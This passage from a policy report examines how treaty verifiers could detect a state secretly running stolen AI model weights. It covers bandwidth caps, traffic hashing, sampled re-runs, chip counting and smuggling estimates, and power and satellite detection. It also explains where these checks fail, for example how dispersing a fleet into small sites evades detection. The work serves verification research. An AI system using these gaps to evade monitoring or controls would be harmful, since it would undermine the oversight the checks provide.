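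*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) tested the kind of bandwidth limit that Scher and Thiergart proposed, on two servers with two Nvidia A100s each. Training sent at least 1 GB per second between the servers. Text inference averaged about 10 kB per second, a hundred-thousandth as much. Image generation used up to 700 kB per second, so a cap of 1 MB per second would have allowed all the inference tested while making training impractically slow.

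Inference with stolen weights would stay under the cap just as easily, and the meter records only how much data passes, not its contents.

Loading a model briefly exceeded the cap in the tests, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin note that any real system would have to allow for this. At 1 MB per second, the 2,500 GB of a 5-trillion-parameter model would take 29 days to load, so operators would need permission to load models faster. A verifier could make that permission conditional on identifying the weights, but would need a different check to identify them.

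### Recording what enters and leaves

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or enforce rules on inference. Fifteen rest on technology that large providers already use commercially, but Ansari judged none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. The ratings are mainly one author's judgement, although a second rater checked seven and agreed on five.

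If a site's traffic were recorded, a verifier could check it later. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that sits on every data link between a site and the outside world. It computes hashes of the traffic, which are short codes that change if the data changes but don't reveal the data. The verifier receives only the hashes, and the operator keeps the data. If the verifier later asks about a particular hash, the operator must produce data that matches it.

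The hashes would prevent the operator from rewriting its records afterwards, but they alone would reveal nothing about an undeclared model. If the device also covered the links to each group of chips, the record would include the weights file as it was loaded.

Little secrecy is lost at this stage because no readable data leaves the site. Storage isn't a serious obstacle either. Cankaya and colleagues allow about 200 bytes of packaging for each output token, so 10,000 agents writing 50 tokens per second would generate roughly 9 TB a day. The device is still a design, and they expect a small team of engineers to need a few months to build a demonstration version. It would work only at a physically monitored site where all traffic passes through it.

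### Re-running a sample

The next step is to test whether the declared model produced the recorded output. In Cankaya's proposal, the verifier picks hashes at random and the operator supplies the matching data to a closed computing facility on its own site. Computers trusted by each side and computers from a third party separately rerun the request using the declared model. They release a verdict only if they agree.

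The most direct test for a stolen model is to rerun the declared model and check whether it reproduces the output. If the operator used a different model, the declared one would almost certainly fail to do so. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes a related test that measures how well a permitted computation predicts each output token. Text from a different model would generally be harder to predict.

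A verifier doesn't have to re-run much. If a share $p$ of the recorded work is undeclared and the verifier checks $n$ random pieces of it, the chance of finding at least one is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

Suppose the stolen model's share of the records equals its share of the chips, and its output fails every check. In the state with 1.5 million H100-equivalents, 1,000 checks a day would have a 36 percent chance of finding the hacking fleet on the first day and would almost certainly find it within a month. The chance of finding a single copy of the model would be 1.5 percent in a day, 37 percent in a month and over 99 percent in a year. Work at strategic scale has to continue for months, which gives the verifier time to detect it.

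If 1,000 checks find no failures, the verifier can be 95 percent confident that undeclared work is below 0.3 percent of the total. In the larger state, undeclared work could still use up to 4,500 H100-equivalents, several times the hacking fleet. After 10,000 clean checks, that limit falls to about 450.

Errors make detection harder. In the same state, 1,000 checks a day would hit the hacking fleet's work about once every two days. If one honest check in 1,000 also failed because of a hardware fault or a missing record, false alarms would be twice as common as real ones. Cankaya wants both sides to agree beforehand on how to tell a fault from a violation, but the proposal doesn't cover the investigation.

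One reader objected that exact re-runs would force operators to freeze their whole software stack. Cankaya replied that inference usually gives identical results under fixed conditions, and the reader conceded the point for inference but not for training. However, Cankaya has so far demonstrated exact re-runs on a model with 4 billion parameters, about a thousandth of the size assumed here for a stolen model.

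Re-running also requires much more trust than recording. A device built by a rival has to process the operator's prompts, outputs and weights, and Cankaya accepts that there is practically no tolerance for leaks. Zero-knowledge proofs could avoid this by showing mathematically that a computation was done correctly without disclosing the private data used in it. One existing system took 803 seconds on an A100 to prove a single pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. Cankaya estimates that a model 100 times larger would take ten times as long per proof. At that rate, a thousand dedicated chips could complete about 10,800 proofs a day, but the estimate extrapolates far beyond any model researchers have tested.

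### Lists of approved models

A re-run can show that the operator used the model it declared, but not that the operator was entitled to use it, so a treaty would also need a list of approved models. The MIRI draft's whitelist covers training techniques, not models. Harack and colleagues suggest identifying each model by a fingerprint of its weights and possibly banning inference with any model whose fingerprint is unknown. Under such a rule, a verifier could catch the stolen model without recognising it, by finding that its fingerprint wasn't on the list.

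The fingerprints reveal almost nothing, but approval could be intrusive if it involved testing the model. Each entry would also need evidence of the model's origin. Harack and colleagues describe a proof of training, which lets a verifier confirm that the declared data and code produced these exact weights. A thief would have no such proof, but the developers of models that predate the treaty might not have one either, so the verifier would need other evidence. For example, developers could register fingerprints of their weights with the technical body, which could then recognise an exact copy in another state's application.

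The list would start fairly short, since the drafters counted between 50 and 100 models trained with more than $10^{24}$ operations by mid-2025. But many people modify open models, and each modified version has a new fingerprint. Harack and colleagues think a strict ban on unknown models may be impractical for this reason.

They judge that states couldn't verify detailed rules on data-centre computation today, but could after five years of serious effort. That is compatible with Ansari's bleaker ratings, which describe current technology. So a treaty signed soon would probably have to operate for years without a reliable way to identify the model.

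### Inspectors and staff

Inspectors need no new technology. The drafters point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites, and to the two resident inspectors at each American nuclear power plant. In a data centre, inspectors could count chips, examine the cabling and confirm that the recording devices were in place, but they couldn't see which weights a rack held.

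Some of the engineers who adapted and maintained the stolen model would probably realise where it came from. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes whistleblower programmes as relatively simple and ready to use, and interviews as having good precedents. Neither has a known success rate. Whistleblowing depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are, and interviews depend on how well those people can lie.

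Interviews could also expose unrelated secrets, so a state would want to restrict the questions. It might accept a narrow question about a model's origin more readily than a general one about its use. These methods matter more for the smaller fleets, because Baker and colleagues designed their overall scheme for uses of thousands of chips over several months. That would cover the 10,000 research agents but not a hacking operation on 270 Blackwell chips.

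### Military sites

Military planning and hacking would probably take place at the sites where inspectors have the least access. Article VII allows checks to vary with how likely a site is to be used for AI and how sensitive it is. A sensitive site might have more automated monitoring and admit fewer foreign inspectors. The drafters recognise that armed forces and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring, but still expect some verification that their chips aren't doing dangerous AI work. They also worry that states might see unequal treatment as unfair.

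Automated monitoring of power or bandwidth could still reveal large-scale training at such a site. Identifying the model would require access to records of its work, which in a military data centre could include war plans and intelligence reports. Harack and colleagues think armed forces could eventually prove that they were following the rules without revealing anything else, even the location of their chips. They also suggest letting a state delay checks until its records are less sensitive. A delay of several months would protect current operations, but the verifier would learn of a violation only after the state had benefited from it.

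If negotiators can't agree on such checks, they could instead limit how many chips each state may keep under lighter monitoring. The limit would have to be very low to matter. An allowance of 1,000 H100-equivalents would rule out the whole-force fleet and the 10,000 research agents, but would still support both the theatre headquarters and 1,000 break-in attempts a day.

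## Would an undeclared fleet be detected?

If a state doesn't register the chips running the stolen model, other states have to find them without its help. They can search for the site, trace the chips through makers and dealers, or rely on someone involved to disclose the fleet. Large sites are much easier to see than small ones, so the success of a search depends heavily on how much power and space each fleet needs.

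### Power and floor space

Scher and Thiergart estimate that a data centre with 5,000 H100s needs about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. That is 1.2 kW per chip. The H100 itself draws up to 0.7 kW, and the rest of the server and the building use the remainder. At the same rate, 1,000 H100s would need 1.2 MW and 100,000 would need 120 MW.

These figures may be slightly low. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), a large AI site typically draws 1.3 times as much power as its computing equipment. If the 6 MW covers little besides the servers, the true figure is closer to 1.6 kW per chip.

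A GB300 draws up to 1.4 kW, twice as much as an H100. If overheads scale in proportion, it needs 2.4 kW in total, or about 1 kW per H100-equivalent. The floor space in the table assumes Nvidia's racks of 72 chips and three square metres per rack, including a share of the aisles. Cooling and electrical equipment would need more room, often outdoors.

| Fleet | Blackwell chips | Racks | Floor space, in square metres | Power, in MW | Power with H100s instead, in MW |
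|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One copy: planning cell, or up to 30 break-in attempts a day | 9 | 1 | 3 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Theatre headquarters | 93 | 2 | 6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 1,000 break-in attempts a day | 270 | 4 | 12 | 0.65 | 1.3 |
| Whole force, 500,000 users | 4,600 | 64 | 190 | 11 | 22 |
| 10,000 research agents, inference only | 4,200 | 59 | 180 | 10 | 20 |
| 10,000 research agents, small experiments | 12,000 | 167 | 500 | 29 | 44 |
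| 10,000 research agents, larger experiments | 44,000 | 612 | 1,800 | 106 | 140 |

The hacking fleet would fit in a bedroom and use about as much electricity as 600 homes, which is less than many hospitals and factories use. The whole-force military fleet would need about 11 MW, which is ordinary for a data centre. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2023 estimate that about 500 data centres worldwide had a capacity above 10 MW.

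Only the research project with larger experiments would use as much power as heavy industry, and it would still draw only about a tenth as much as the largest AI sites. According to Epoch AI, several American sites were due to pass 1 GW in 2026, and such sites typically cost about $30 billion per gigawatt, including chips. At that rate, the research project with small experiments would cost almost $900 million. The hacking fleet would cost about $20 million, a minor purchase for an intelligence service.

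### What the treaty's drafters expect to work

An appendix to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the MIRI draft, rates ways of finding groups of chips of different sizes, measured in H100-equivalents. Most of the ratings are for states checking on each other. A separate set covers governments looking for chips in their own countries. Those ratings rely partly on domestic police and regulators, who would be little help if their own government were hiding the chips.

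| Method | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and aircraft | strong | strong | partial | – | – |
| Monitoring of electrical power | strong | strong | – | – | – |
| Supply-chain tracking | strong | strong | strong | strong | strong |
| Inspections | strong | strong | strong | strong | partial |
| Black-market monitoring | – | strong | strong | strong | strong |
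| Whistleblowers | strong | strong | strong | strong | strong |
| Interviews and human intelligence | partial | partial | partial | partial | partial |
| Location tracking by chip firmware | – | – | – | partial | partial |

Here "strong" stands for the drafters' "very useful", and "partial" means somewhat useful but not reliable. A dash means they gave no rating.

A site with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents usually covers a large area, has an electrical substation and gives off enough heat to show up in thermal images. The largest sites also need big transmission lines, which are visible even in public satellite images. Aluminium smelters and desalination plants have similar lines, so the drafters suggest that inspectors might visit every smelter to check that nobody has secretly turned one into a data centre. They doubt that any large data centre already runs on buried lines, because burying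 them takes a long time and the work would show up in satellite images.

A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents needs only about 1 MW, so it can do without most of this infrastructure. Thermal images add little independent evidence at that size, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, and a building with ordinary power use will probably give off an ordinary amount of heat.

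The methods still rated strong at 1,000 and below mostly track chips or people. Inspections are an exception, but they depend on the other methods to identify which building to visit. The drafters describe inspections mainly as a way to confirm or rule out a suspicion.

The drafters also expect the search for small groups of chips to take much longer. They want sites above 10,000 H100-equivalents registered on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Finding the remaining groups could take until the second year. A planning cell running one copy of the model on 23 H100-equivalents could therefore go unnoticed for a year or more, even if the search ran on schedule.

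### Could a state hide 5,000 chips?

Scher worked on both documents, but the earlier one is more pessimistic about finding sites. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought a state that already had the chips could probably hide a cluster of 5,000. AI chips don't look very distinctive, and some H100s are air-cooled like ordinary servers. Newer chips often need liquid cooling, but Scher and Thiergart thought a capable state could disguise this fairly easily. They also considered the cluster's power draw, 6 MW, too small to be a useful clue.

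The two views don't strictly conflict, because 5,000 lies between the sizes at which the draft rates satellites as partial and strong. But those ratings apply to chips in one place, and an inference fleet can be spread out. At a single site, the whole-force fleet of 12,000 H100-equivalents would be in the range where satellites and power monitoring work well. If it were split into 12 sites of 1,000, it would be in the range where satellites are unreliable and power monitoring has no rating. Splitting up a training run is slow and difficult, but copies of a model can work independently at different sites. More sites do mean more staff, more equipment orders and more chances for a mistake.

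Power monitoring also can't easily distinguish AI data centres from others. More than 80 percent of data-centre power went to non-AI work, according to a 2024 estimate that Scher and Thiergart cite. They also note that the US Navy has at least 100 reactors, each producing tens to low hundreds of megawatts of electricity. Even the research project with small experiments would need less power than many of these reactors can supply, so a state with similar reactors might not need the public grid. Scher and Thiergart recommend against putting AI data centres in sensitive military facilities, where verification would be much harder, but military planning and hacking are the uses most likely to be run there.

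Epoch AI used satellite images to estimate the power and computing capacity of 13 large American data centres. It measured the chillers and cooling towers at each site, checked the results against permits and company announcements, and described the margins of error as surprisingly narrow.

Together, the 13 sites had about 2.5 million H100-equivalents in late 2025, or 190,000 each on average. The whole-force fleet would be about a sixteenth of that average, and the hacking fleet less than half a percent. The survey left out about 85 percent of the world's chips, although many of those were probably in sites that Epoch AI hadn't covered yet. The companies had also announced or filed permits for most of the sites it names. The survey is therefore good evidence that analysts can estimate the size of a known site, but weak evidence that they can find a secret one.

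Searching for small sites also produces many false alarms. Suppose a country has 10,000 buildings that each draw about a megawatt, and one of them contains the hacking fleet. A method that flags 90 percent of hidden fleets and 1 percent of ordinary buildings would flag about 100 buildings that contain no fleet. Inspectors might manage 100 visits, but at a false-alarm rate of 10 percent they would have about 1,000 buildings to visit.

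Both the draft's ratings and Scher and Thiergart's view are expert judgements, and neither document reports a test of them. A government could test such judgements by setting up several sites of different sizes in its own country and asking analysts who don't know the locations to find them from satellite and electricity data. The results should include false alarms as well as hits. If analysts also listed the sites they knew of before states first declared theirs, comparing the lists would show how many they had missed, at least among the sites states were willing to declare.

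American intelligence agencies may already have better methods than the public knows about. But IFP, an American think tank, recommended in 2026 that they develop their own means of monitoring AI computing power. This suggests that IFP doesn't consider the existing methods adequate.

### Counting China's chips

The other approach is to count the chips a state has obtained and see how many are missing from its declaration:

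$$H = S - D - B$$

Here $H$ is the number of hidden chips, $S$ is the total number of chips the state has made or bought, $D$ is the number it has declared and $B$ is the number inspectors have confirmed as destroyed. Inspectors can count $D$ and $B$ fairly accurately, so almost all the uncertainty is in $S$.

Most of the public evidence concerns China, because of American export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that about 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI's figures imply that legal purchases and domestic production had supplied another 1.1 to 1.2 million, for a total of about 1.8 million, of which smuggling would account for roughly a third. Uncertainty about smuggling alone gives that total a range of roughly 1.4 to 2.8 million.

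One of the two methods Epoch AI used to reach its estimate was to add up the chips that indictments and news investigations described as diverted or missing, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Half of these come from one case, in which American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware. The indictment explicitly states only that $510 million worth reached China. In another case, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites.

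Most smuggling probably never becomes public, so Epoch AI had to assume what share had come to light. Its median was 25 percent, with a range of 10 to 80 percent. It drew on evidence about tax evasion and corporate fraud because nobody has measured the rate for chips. After allowing for false or exaggerated allegations, this method gave a median of about 530,000. The other method multiplied the number of chip dealers in China by the amount each sells and gave about 700,000.

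Earlier estimates are similar. The Center for a New American Security estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, and the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated a cumulative total of 452,000 H100-equivalents. These estimates are not independent, because ChinaTalk started from the Center's figure and Epoch AI used parts of the Center's model for its dealer estimate.

The size of individual deals matters as much as the total. Dealers told reporters that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and one described an order for 2,000. A theatre headquarters would need about 360 H100s and the hacking fleet about 1,100, so one or two black-market orders of these sizes could supply either. Another broker's $120 million order was so large that Nvidia sent staff to inspect the installation, but Epoch AI still counts the order's 2,400 chips as diverted to China.

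These cases give some reason to doubt the strong rating for supply-chain tracking, at least for small fleets. Under Epoch AI's median assumption, three-quarters of the chips diverted so far left no public trace. A treaty would give inspectors more evidence than the public has. The MIRI draft would have them check sales records from chip makers such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, and from server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. The draft argues that even secret government projects probably bought their chips through traceable channels at some point. That may be true of most Nvidia chips, but if China stole the model, inspectors would be relying on a Chinese company for Huawei's sales records.

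Epoch AI notes that smuggling is easier to discover than a shipment is to stop, because catching a repeat offender reveals earlier deals. Such discoveries help a verifier estimate the total stock of chips, but they may come years after the chips have started running the model.

Chips that China buys legally should be easier to trace, because the sales leave records with an American company. According to FDD (2026), an American think tank, the US government has allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 in exchange for a quarter of the revenue, and the Chinese government has reportedly let Alibaba, DeepSeek and ByteDance buy it. These sales increase China's stock of chips, and FDD says the H200 is far better than any Chinese competitor.

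Domestic production is probably harder to check. IFP's *The H20 Problem* reports that Taiwan's TSMC helped produce more than three million advanced dies for Chinese AI efforts, in some cases against American rules. A die is the piece of silicon that does the calculating, and Huawei's Ascend 910C uses two, so three million would be enough for about 1.5 million chips. Some would have been faulty, and if a verifier's estimate of the faulty share were off by ten percentage points, the count would be off by 150,000 chips. Huawei also stockpiled dies and high-bandwidth memory before the controls took effect, and components in storage don't appear in any record of finished accelerators. New production would be easier to monitor once a treaty was in force, since Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories worldwide that are necessary for making AI chips.

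A small error in the total could therefore hide a large fleet. If outsiders misjudged a stock of 1.8 million H100-equivalents by 5 percent, they could miss 90,000. That is three times as many as the research project with small experiments would need, and more than 130 times as many as the hacking fleet would. Inspectors could reduce the error with serial numbers and spot checks, but to rule out the hacking fleet by counting alone, they would have to account for more than 99.9 percent of the chips.

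A treaty inventory could still include smuggled chips. Companies probably bought most of them for commercial use, and selling them isn't illegal in China. The owners could declare them and keep running their businesses. The number missing from the inventory would probably be much smaller than the number smuggled, unless the state had set some aside in advance.

### The covert project in *AI 2040*

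A supplement to *AI 2040*, a scenario published by AI Futures Project in 2026, probably has the most detailed public estimate of how many chips a state could set aside. *AI 2040* recommends what it calls Plan A, in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development, delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They trace existing chips and move them to licensed data centres that the other side can inspect.

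The supplement quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A* considers a Chinese effort that starts diverting chips a year before the deal. It assumes that the United States carries out Plan A competently and that China is competent at diverting chips. It estimates that by the time the deal begins, China could have between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power (80 percent interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation.

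The median estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, nearly as many as OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. It is this large because the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029 in the scenario. The estimate also doesn't account for the chance that someone discovers the project later. In one branch of the scenario, the covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents.

Other accounts of Plan A give similar shares. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports that investigators could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips. The remaining 1.5 percent is slightly above the top of the interval. In a podcast summary, Rodriguez and Cox say that about 99 percent of AI computing power is in large data centres that states could declare. Both accounts describe the same project, so they don't independently confirm its estimate.

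Epoch AI's smuggling report implies that the world had about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Applying the interval to that stock would give about 22,000 to 310,000 H100-equivalents. Even the low end would be more than enough for the whole-force military fleet, or for more than 30 hacking fleets. The middle of the range would cover the research project with small experiments, and the high end would cover the larger project. The shares might not apply exactly, because investigators today have none of Plan A's tracking measures and China has a different share of the world's chips.

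In the scenario, a covert project would advance slowly because it has so little hardware. If half of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents go to AI research, a covert project with 500,000 has 1/200 as much compute as that research. With the same research labour, it would advance at about 9 percent of the speed in Tadepalli's model. It would probably have less labour too, although it could also learn from leaked or published ideas.

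Slow research progress matters much less to a state that has stolen a finished model. The state can use the model for military planning or hacking from the first day, even if its research falls further behind each year. So a covert project that poses little threat in a race to superintelligence could still be large enough to run a stolen model at strategic scale.

The scenario predicts with great confidence that no covert project would remain by 2040, because it expects better lie detectors and ways to verify AI use without revealing secrets. Even without such technology, it says, with less confidence, that other states would very likely detect a project with 500,000 H100-equivalents. It adds that members of its team had different intuitions about covert projects and that their uncertainty remains substantial.

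One commenter on *AI 2040* put the chance that espionage would uncover a covert project at more than 70 percent, assuming the project used about 100,000 processors and both governments feared AI enough to destroy their own chip factories. Spies would probably have more trouble finding a four-rack hacking fleet if governments were less afraid of AI. The commenter also believed that most such processors break after about five years of use. If so, a large covert fleet would need a steady supply of replacements, but the hacking fleet would need only about 50 Blackwell chips a year.

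The supplement's standard of unambiguous evidence is also quite strict. A state might learn enough to demand an inspection long before it had proof, and a refusal would be informative. It would be less informative if the suspected fleet were small and at a military base, because the government could plausibly have other reasons to refuse.

### Clues from people and electricity

Constant electricity use could help investigators choose between buildings they already suspected, but it would be a poor way to find an undeclared fleet. A fleet that runs agents around the clock would use a steady amount of electricity, which might be odd in an office building, but ordinary data centres, cold stores and many factories also run day and night. The load from a planning fleet would rise and fall more, as it does in many offices, because military staff work in shifts.

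People may be the best source of evidence. The MIRI drafters list researchers, data-centre operators, cooling technicians and hardware sellers among those who might know about an undeclared site. If each person has a 1 percent chance of revealing the fleet in a given year, the formula used for random checks gives an 18 percent chance of exposure that year for a group of 20, and an 87 percent chance for a group of 200. At 0.1 percent per person, the chances fall to 2 and 18 percent. Nobody knows the right figure, which would vary greatly between countries. The formula also assumes that people decide independently, but a single arrest could frighten everyone else into silence.

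The number of people who know the secret could differ greatly from the number who use the model. The campaign of 1,000 hacking operations a day might need 1,250 staff, but most of them could work without knowing where the chips were or where the model came from. The 10,000 research agents might need about 1,000 researchers to direct them. AI researchers would be more likely to recognise a stolen model and would need to know what hardware their experiments could use. The research project is therefore probably the most exposed to whistleblowers, and it also uses the most power and chips.

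The drafters expect whistleblowers partly because states would sign such a treaty only if fear of AI were already widespread. This expectation is plausible for a secret attempt to build superintelligence, but someone who would report that might see nothing wrong with using an existing model to defend their country. The drafters' strong rating for whistleblowers may therefore not apply fully to inference.

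Official documents can also provide evidence of chip purchases. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* draws on thousands of AI-related purchasing documents that the Chinese military published over three years. They show the military acquiring advanced American chips. Such documents could help a verifier estimate the military's stock before a treaty, but a state that wanted to hide chips would probably stop publishing the relevant ones.

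### Clues from what the fleet produces

Hacking is the use most likely to leave evidence outside the state, because victims can investigate a break-in. A sudden rise in successful attacks might suggest that a state had acquired a better model, but it would be hard to interpret. Britain's NCSC reported a rise in autumn 2026 and attributed it to tools that don't require stolen weights.

Repeated break-ins at hardened networks that open models couldn't breach would be better evidence. If the attackers left code or instructions behind, the developer of the suspected model could measure how likely the model was to write them. A high likelihood would point to that model, though the attackers might have used a paid account or a distilled copy instead of stolen weights. The developer could search its records for matching requests, and if it found none, theft would become more plausible. Even then,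 the evidence would reveal little about the number or location of the chips.

Military planning would leave hardly any such evidence. Outsiders might attribute better plans to better officers, and in peacetime they might not see the plans at all.

Research results could also stay secret. Other states might become suspicious if a laboratory released models that were much better than its declared chips and published methods could explain. But MiniMax and Zhipu AI already stay within months of the frontier on far smaller budgets than Anthropic's, so an unexplained jump would have to be large to stand out. Other states would also have to rule out distillation before they could blame a hidden fleet.

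## How quickly do these estimates go out of date?

The fleet estimates are based on the software, chips and working habits of late 2026. Better software and chips reduce the number of accelerators a workload needs, while larger models and longer tasks increase it. Within two years, the fleet needed for the same operation could be several times smaller or more than ten times larger.

### Software gains on the same chips

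The GB300's throughput on DeepSeek-R1 rose from 2,907 to 8,064 tokens per second per chip between two rounds of MLPerf six months apart, according to StorageReview's *NVIDIA Sets MLPerf Inference v6.0 Records with Blackwell Ultra Platform*. Nvidia's engineers achieved this on the same hardware by rewriting the code for individual operations, dividing the work among the chips more evenly and separating prefill from decode.

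That result comes from the server test, which limits how long each user waits. In the offline test, R1 ran 1.7 times as fast as before. Llama 3.1 405B, an older model that uses all its parameters for every token, ran 1.5 times as fast in the server test and only 1.2 times as fast offline. The gains also seem to shrink as the software matures. In the next round, a system of 288 GB300s ran R1 offline just 8 percent faster.

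A new model runs further below its maximum throughput than an older one. Shan and colleagues found that throughput on the B200 rose from 300,000 to nearly 500,000 tokens per second per megawatt in the six weeks after DeepSeek V4 Pro came out. On AMD's MI355X, the model at first generated only one or two tokens per second for each user, which is mostly why AMD's engineers could raise throughput more than a hundredfold in 26 days. They did so mainly by replacing generic code with code written for the chip.

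A thief could have a similar start with less help. Even with engineers at several companies working on V4 Pro in the open, one of Nvidia's serving programs used the wrong size for the model's layers. With default settings, it produced corrupted output for more than a week without crashing. A state with a stolen closed model would have to find such faults alone. Its fleet would probably do much less work in the first month than a few months later. After that, further software gains would be harder to get.

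### Better chips

An estimate in H100-equivalents goes out of date as each unit does more inference. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, by Epoch AI's Jason Li, compares 4.6-fold growth in agentic inference with 2.6-fold growth in 8-bit arithmetic. Dividing 4.6 by 2.6 gives 1.77 times as much inference per H100-equivalent after a year. Epoch AI's May 2026 estimate implies almost no gain per H100-equivalent, because it has both arithmetic and the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size growing 3.4-fold a year, the latter mostly because companies were installing more chips. The true rate for a particular stolen model could lie anywhere between the two.

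Inference speed can improve faster than arithmetic speed because newer chips have better memory. Memory bandwidth rises two- to threefold with each generation, according to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, but the delay before data starts to arrive hasn't improved. Large batches therefore benefit more than a single agent that needs its answer quickly.

The savings in electricity can be even larger. NVIDIA says the GB300 runs up to 20 times as many V4 Pro agents per megawatt as the H200. Very little of that gain comes from more energy-efficient arithmetic, since a GB300 draws 0.56 kW per H100-equivalent, compared with 0.7 kW for an H100. The rest comes from memory, faster links between chips and better-tuned software. If a state replaced its Hopper chips with newer ones, its power use could fall much further than its count of H100-equivalents. But a state with a secret fleet can't upgrade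 as freely, because each purchase risks discovery.

### Larger models and longer tasks

The state may need more compute over time, because it may steal a larger successor to the model and will probably give its agents longer tasks. Epoch AI found that the number of tokens Google processes was growing about tenfold a year, as was the estimated total for all providers. Those totals include new users, so they overstate the growth for a fixed group of analysts or hackers. But use can also grow much faster for a while. Emberson found that spending by OpenAI's researchers was doubling about every month.

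Chips generate fewer tokens per second when inputs are longer. Epoch AI estimates that the world's Blackwell chips could generate 6 billion tokens per second for requests with 25,000 input tokens, but only 500 million, a twelfth as many, for requests with 128,000. The estimate assumes that every request is new, so output would fall less on a server that keeps its cache between turns.

Operators can also improve answers by using more inference compute, either to let the model think for longer or to generate many attempts and keep the best. Ord cites research suggesting that using ten times as much inference compute can improve results by the same amount as using three to ten times as much training compute, although the gains often level off after inference compute has grown a few hundred- or thousandfold.

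Newer models don't always need more, however. On Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra needed only about a third of its predecessor's time.

### One fleet after two years

The two cases below show how much these rates could change the estimate that 1,000 break-in attempts a day would need a fleet of 670 H100-equivalents. Both keep the number of attempts the same.

| Change over two years | Shrinking case | Growing case |
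|---|---|---|
| Throughput from better software | 2.8 times | 1.2 times |
| Inference per H100-equivalent from better chips | 3.1 times | no change |
| Active parameters | no change | 2 times |
| Tokens per attempt | no change | 9 times |
| Fleet after two years, in H100-equivalents | 77 | about 10,000 |

In the shrinking case, the state keeps its model, buys new chips, which improve at Jason Li's rate of 1.77-fold a year, and makes a one-time software gain equal to the best in MLPerf. In the growing case, the state keeps its chips, steals a successor model twice as large, and each year triples the tokens it uses per attempt. Tripling is a guess, well below the market's tenfold growth.

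A state with a fixed list of ordinary targets would probably end up nearer the first case, while one that always wanted the newest model for the hardest networks would be nearer the second. Today's estimate is already uncertain by about a factor of five either way, and after two years, changes in use and technology could matter more than all the measurement errors.

### Are stolen weights worth less if inference is expensive?

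Ord argues that heavy use of inference would reduce the value of stolen weights. Suppose training stops producing much better models at about the level of GPT-5, and developers instead get better results by spending 100 times as much inference on each task. The same chips can handle only a hundredth as many tasks. A thief still avoids the cost of training, but most of the total cost now comes from running the model, which theft does not make cheaper.

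Needing 100 times the inference would severely limit a state with few chips. Nine Blackwell chips that could make 30 break-in attempts a day would manage about two a week. Ord makes an exception for someone who needs only a few tasks done very well. The 39 Blackwell chips estimated for the HAWK project would take 250 days instead of 60 hours, which a patient intelligence service might accept for an important enough cipher. But Ord points out that heavy inference also lets weaker models reach the required level, so the service might be able to use an open model instead of stealing one.

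Recent progress doesn't look much like the extreme version of Ord's scenario, if Kaplan is right that it has come mainly from better algorithms.

The argument also depends on how long inference stays expensive. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games fell 13-fold a year. A version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75 percent on the science test GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents. The cost falls fastest just after a model first reaches a score, at 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. At 13-fold a year, Ord's hundredfold cost would disappear in less than two years.

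A thief would miss most of that fall, because it comes largely from switching models, and someone who had stolen o3 would still be running o3. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) used 21,024 posted prices to estimate that the price of an unchanged model fell by about 10 percent a year, while the price adjusted for quality fell by about half. Posted prices aren't costs, and a thief could cut its own costs with better software. To get the rest of the saving, it would have to distil the stolen model into a smaller one or move to a newer one.

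Zhu's quality-adjusted price decline is also far slower than 13-fold. This is probably partly because a single cheap model is enough to lower Roodman and Bye's figure, whereas Zhu estimates the general movement of prices at a given quality. The choice of benchmarks also matters, since leaving out those whose questions may have leaked into training data changes Zhu's annual rate by two-thirds. The price per completed task stopped falling altogether, because reasoning models' token use grew faster than the price per token fell. This supports Ord, at least for buyers who move to each new kind of model.

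In a reply to Ord, Epoch AI accepts that harder tasks carry a lasting cost, because they take more steps and the developer can't spread that cost over many users as it can with training. But the cost of a given task falls quickly once newer models can do it. An actor with few chips would therefore get the least use from a stolen model's newest and most expensive abilities, which are the main reason to steal it. By the time those abilities are cheap, an open model may have them too.

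### How long does a stolen model stay valuable?

While developers keep training better models, a frontier model's lead lasts only months. Epoch AI found, using its index of general capability, that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The average gap is about the same as that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

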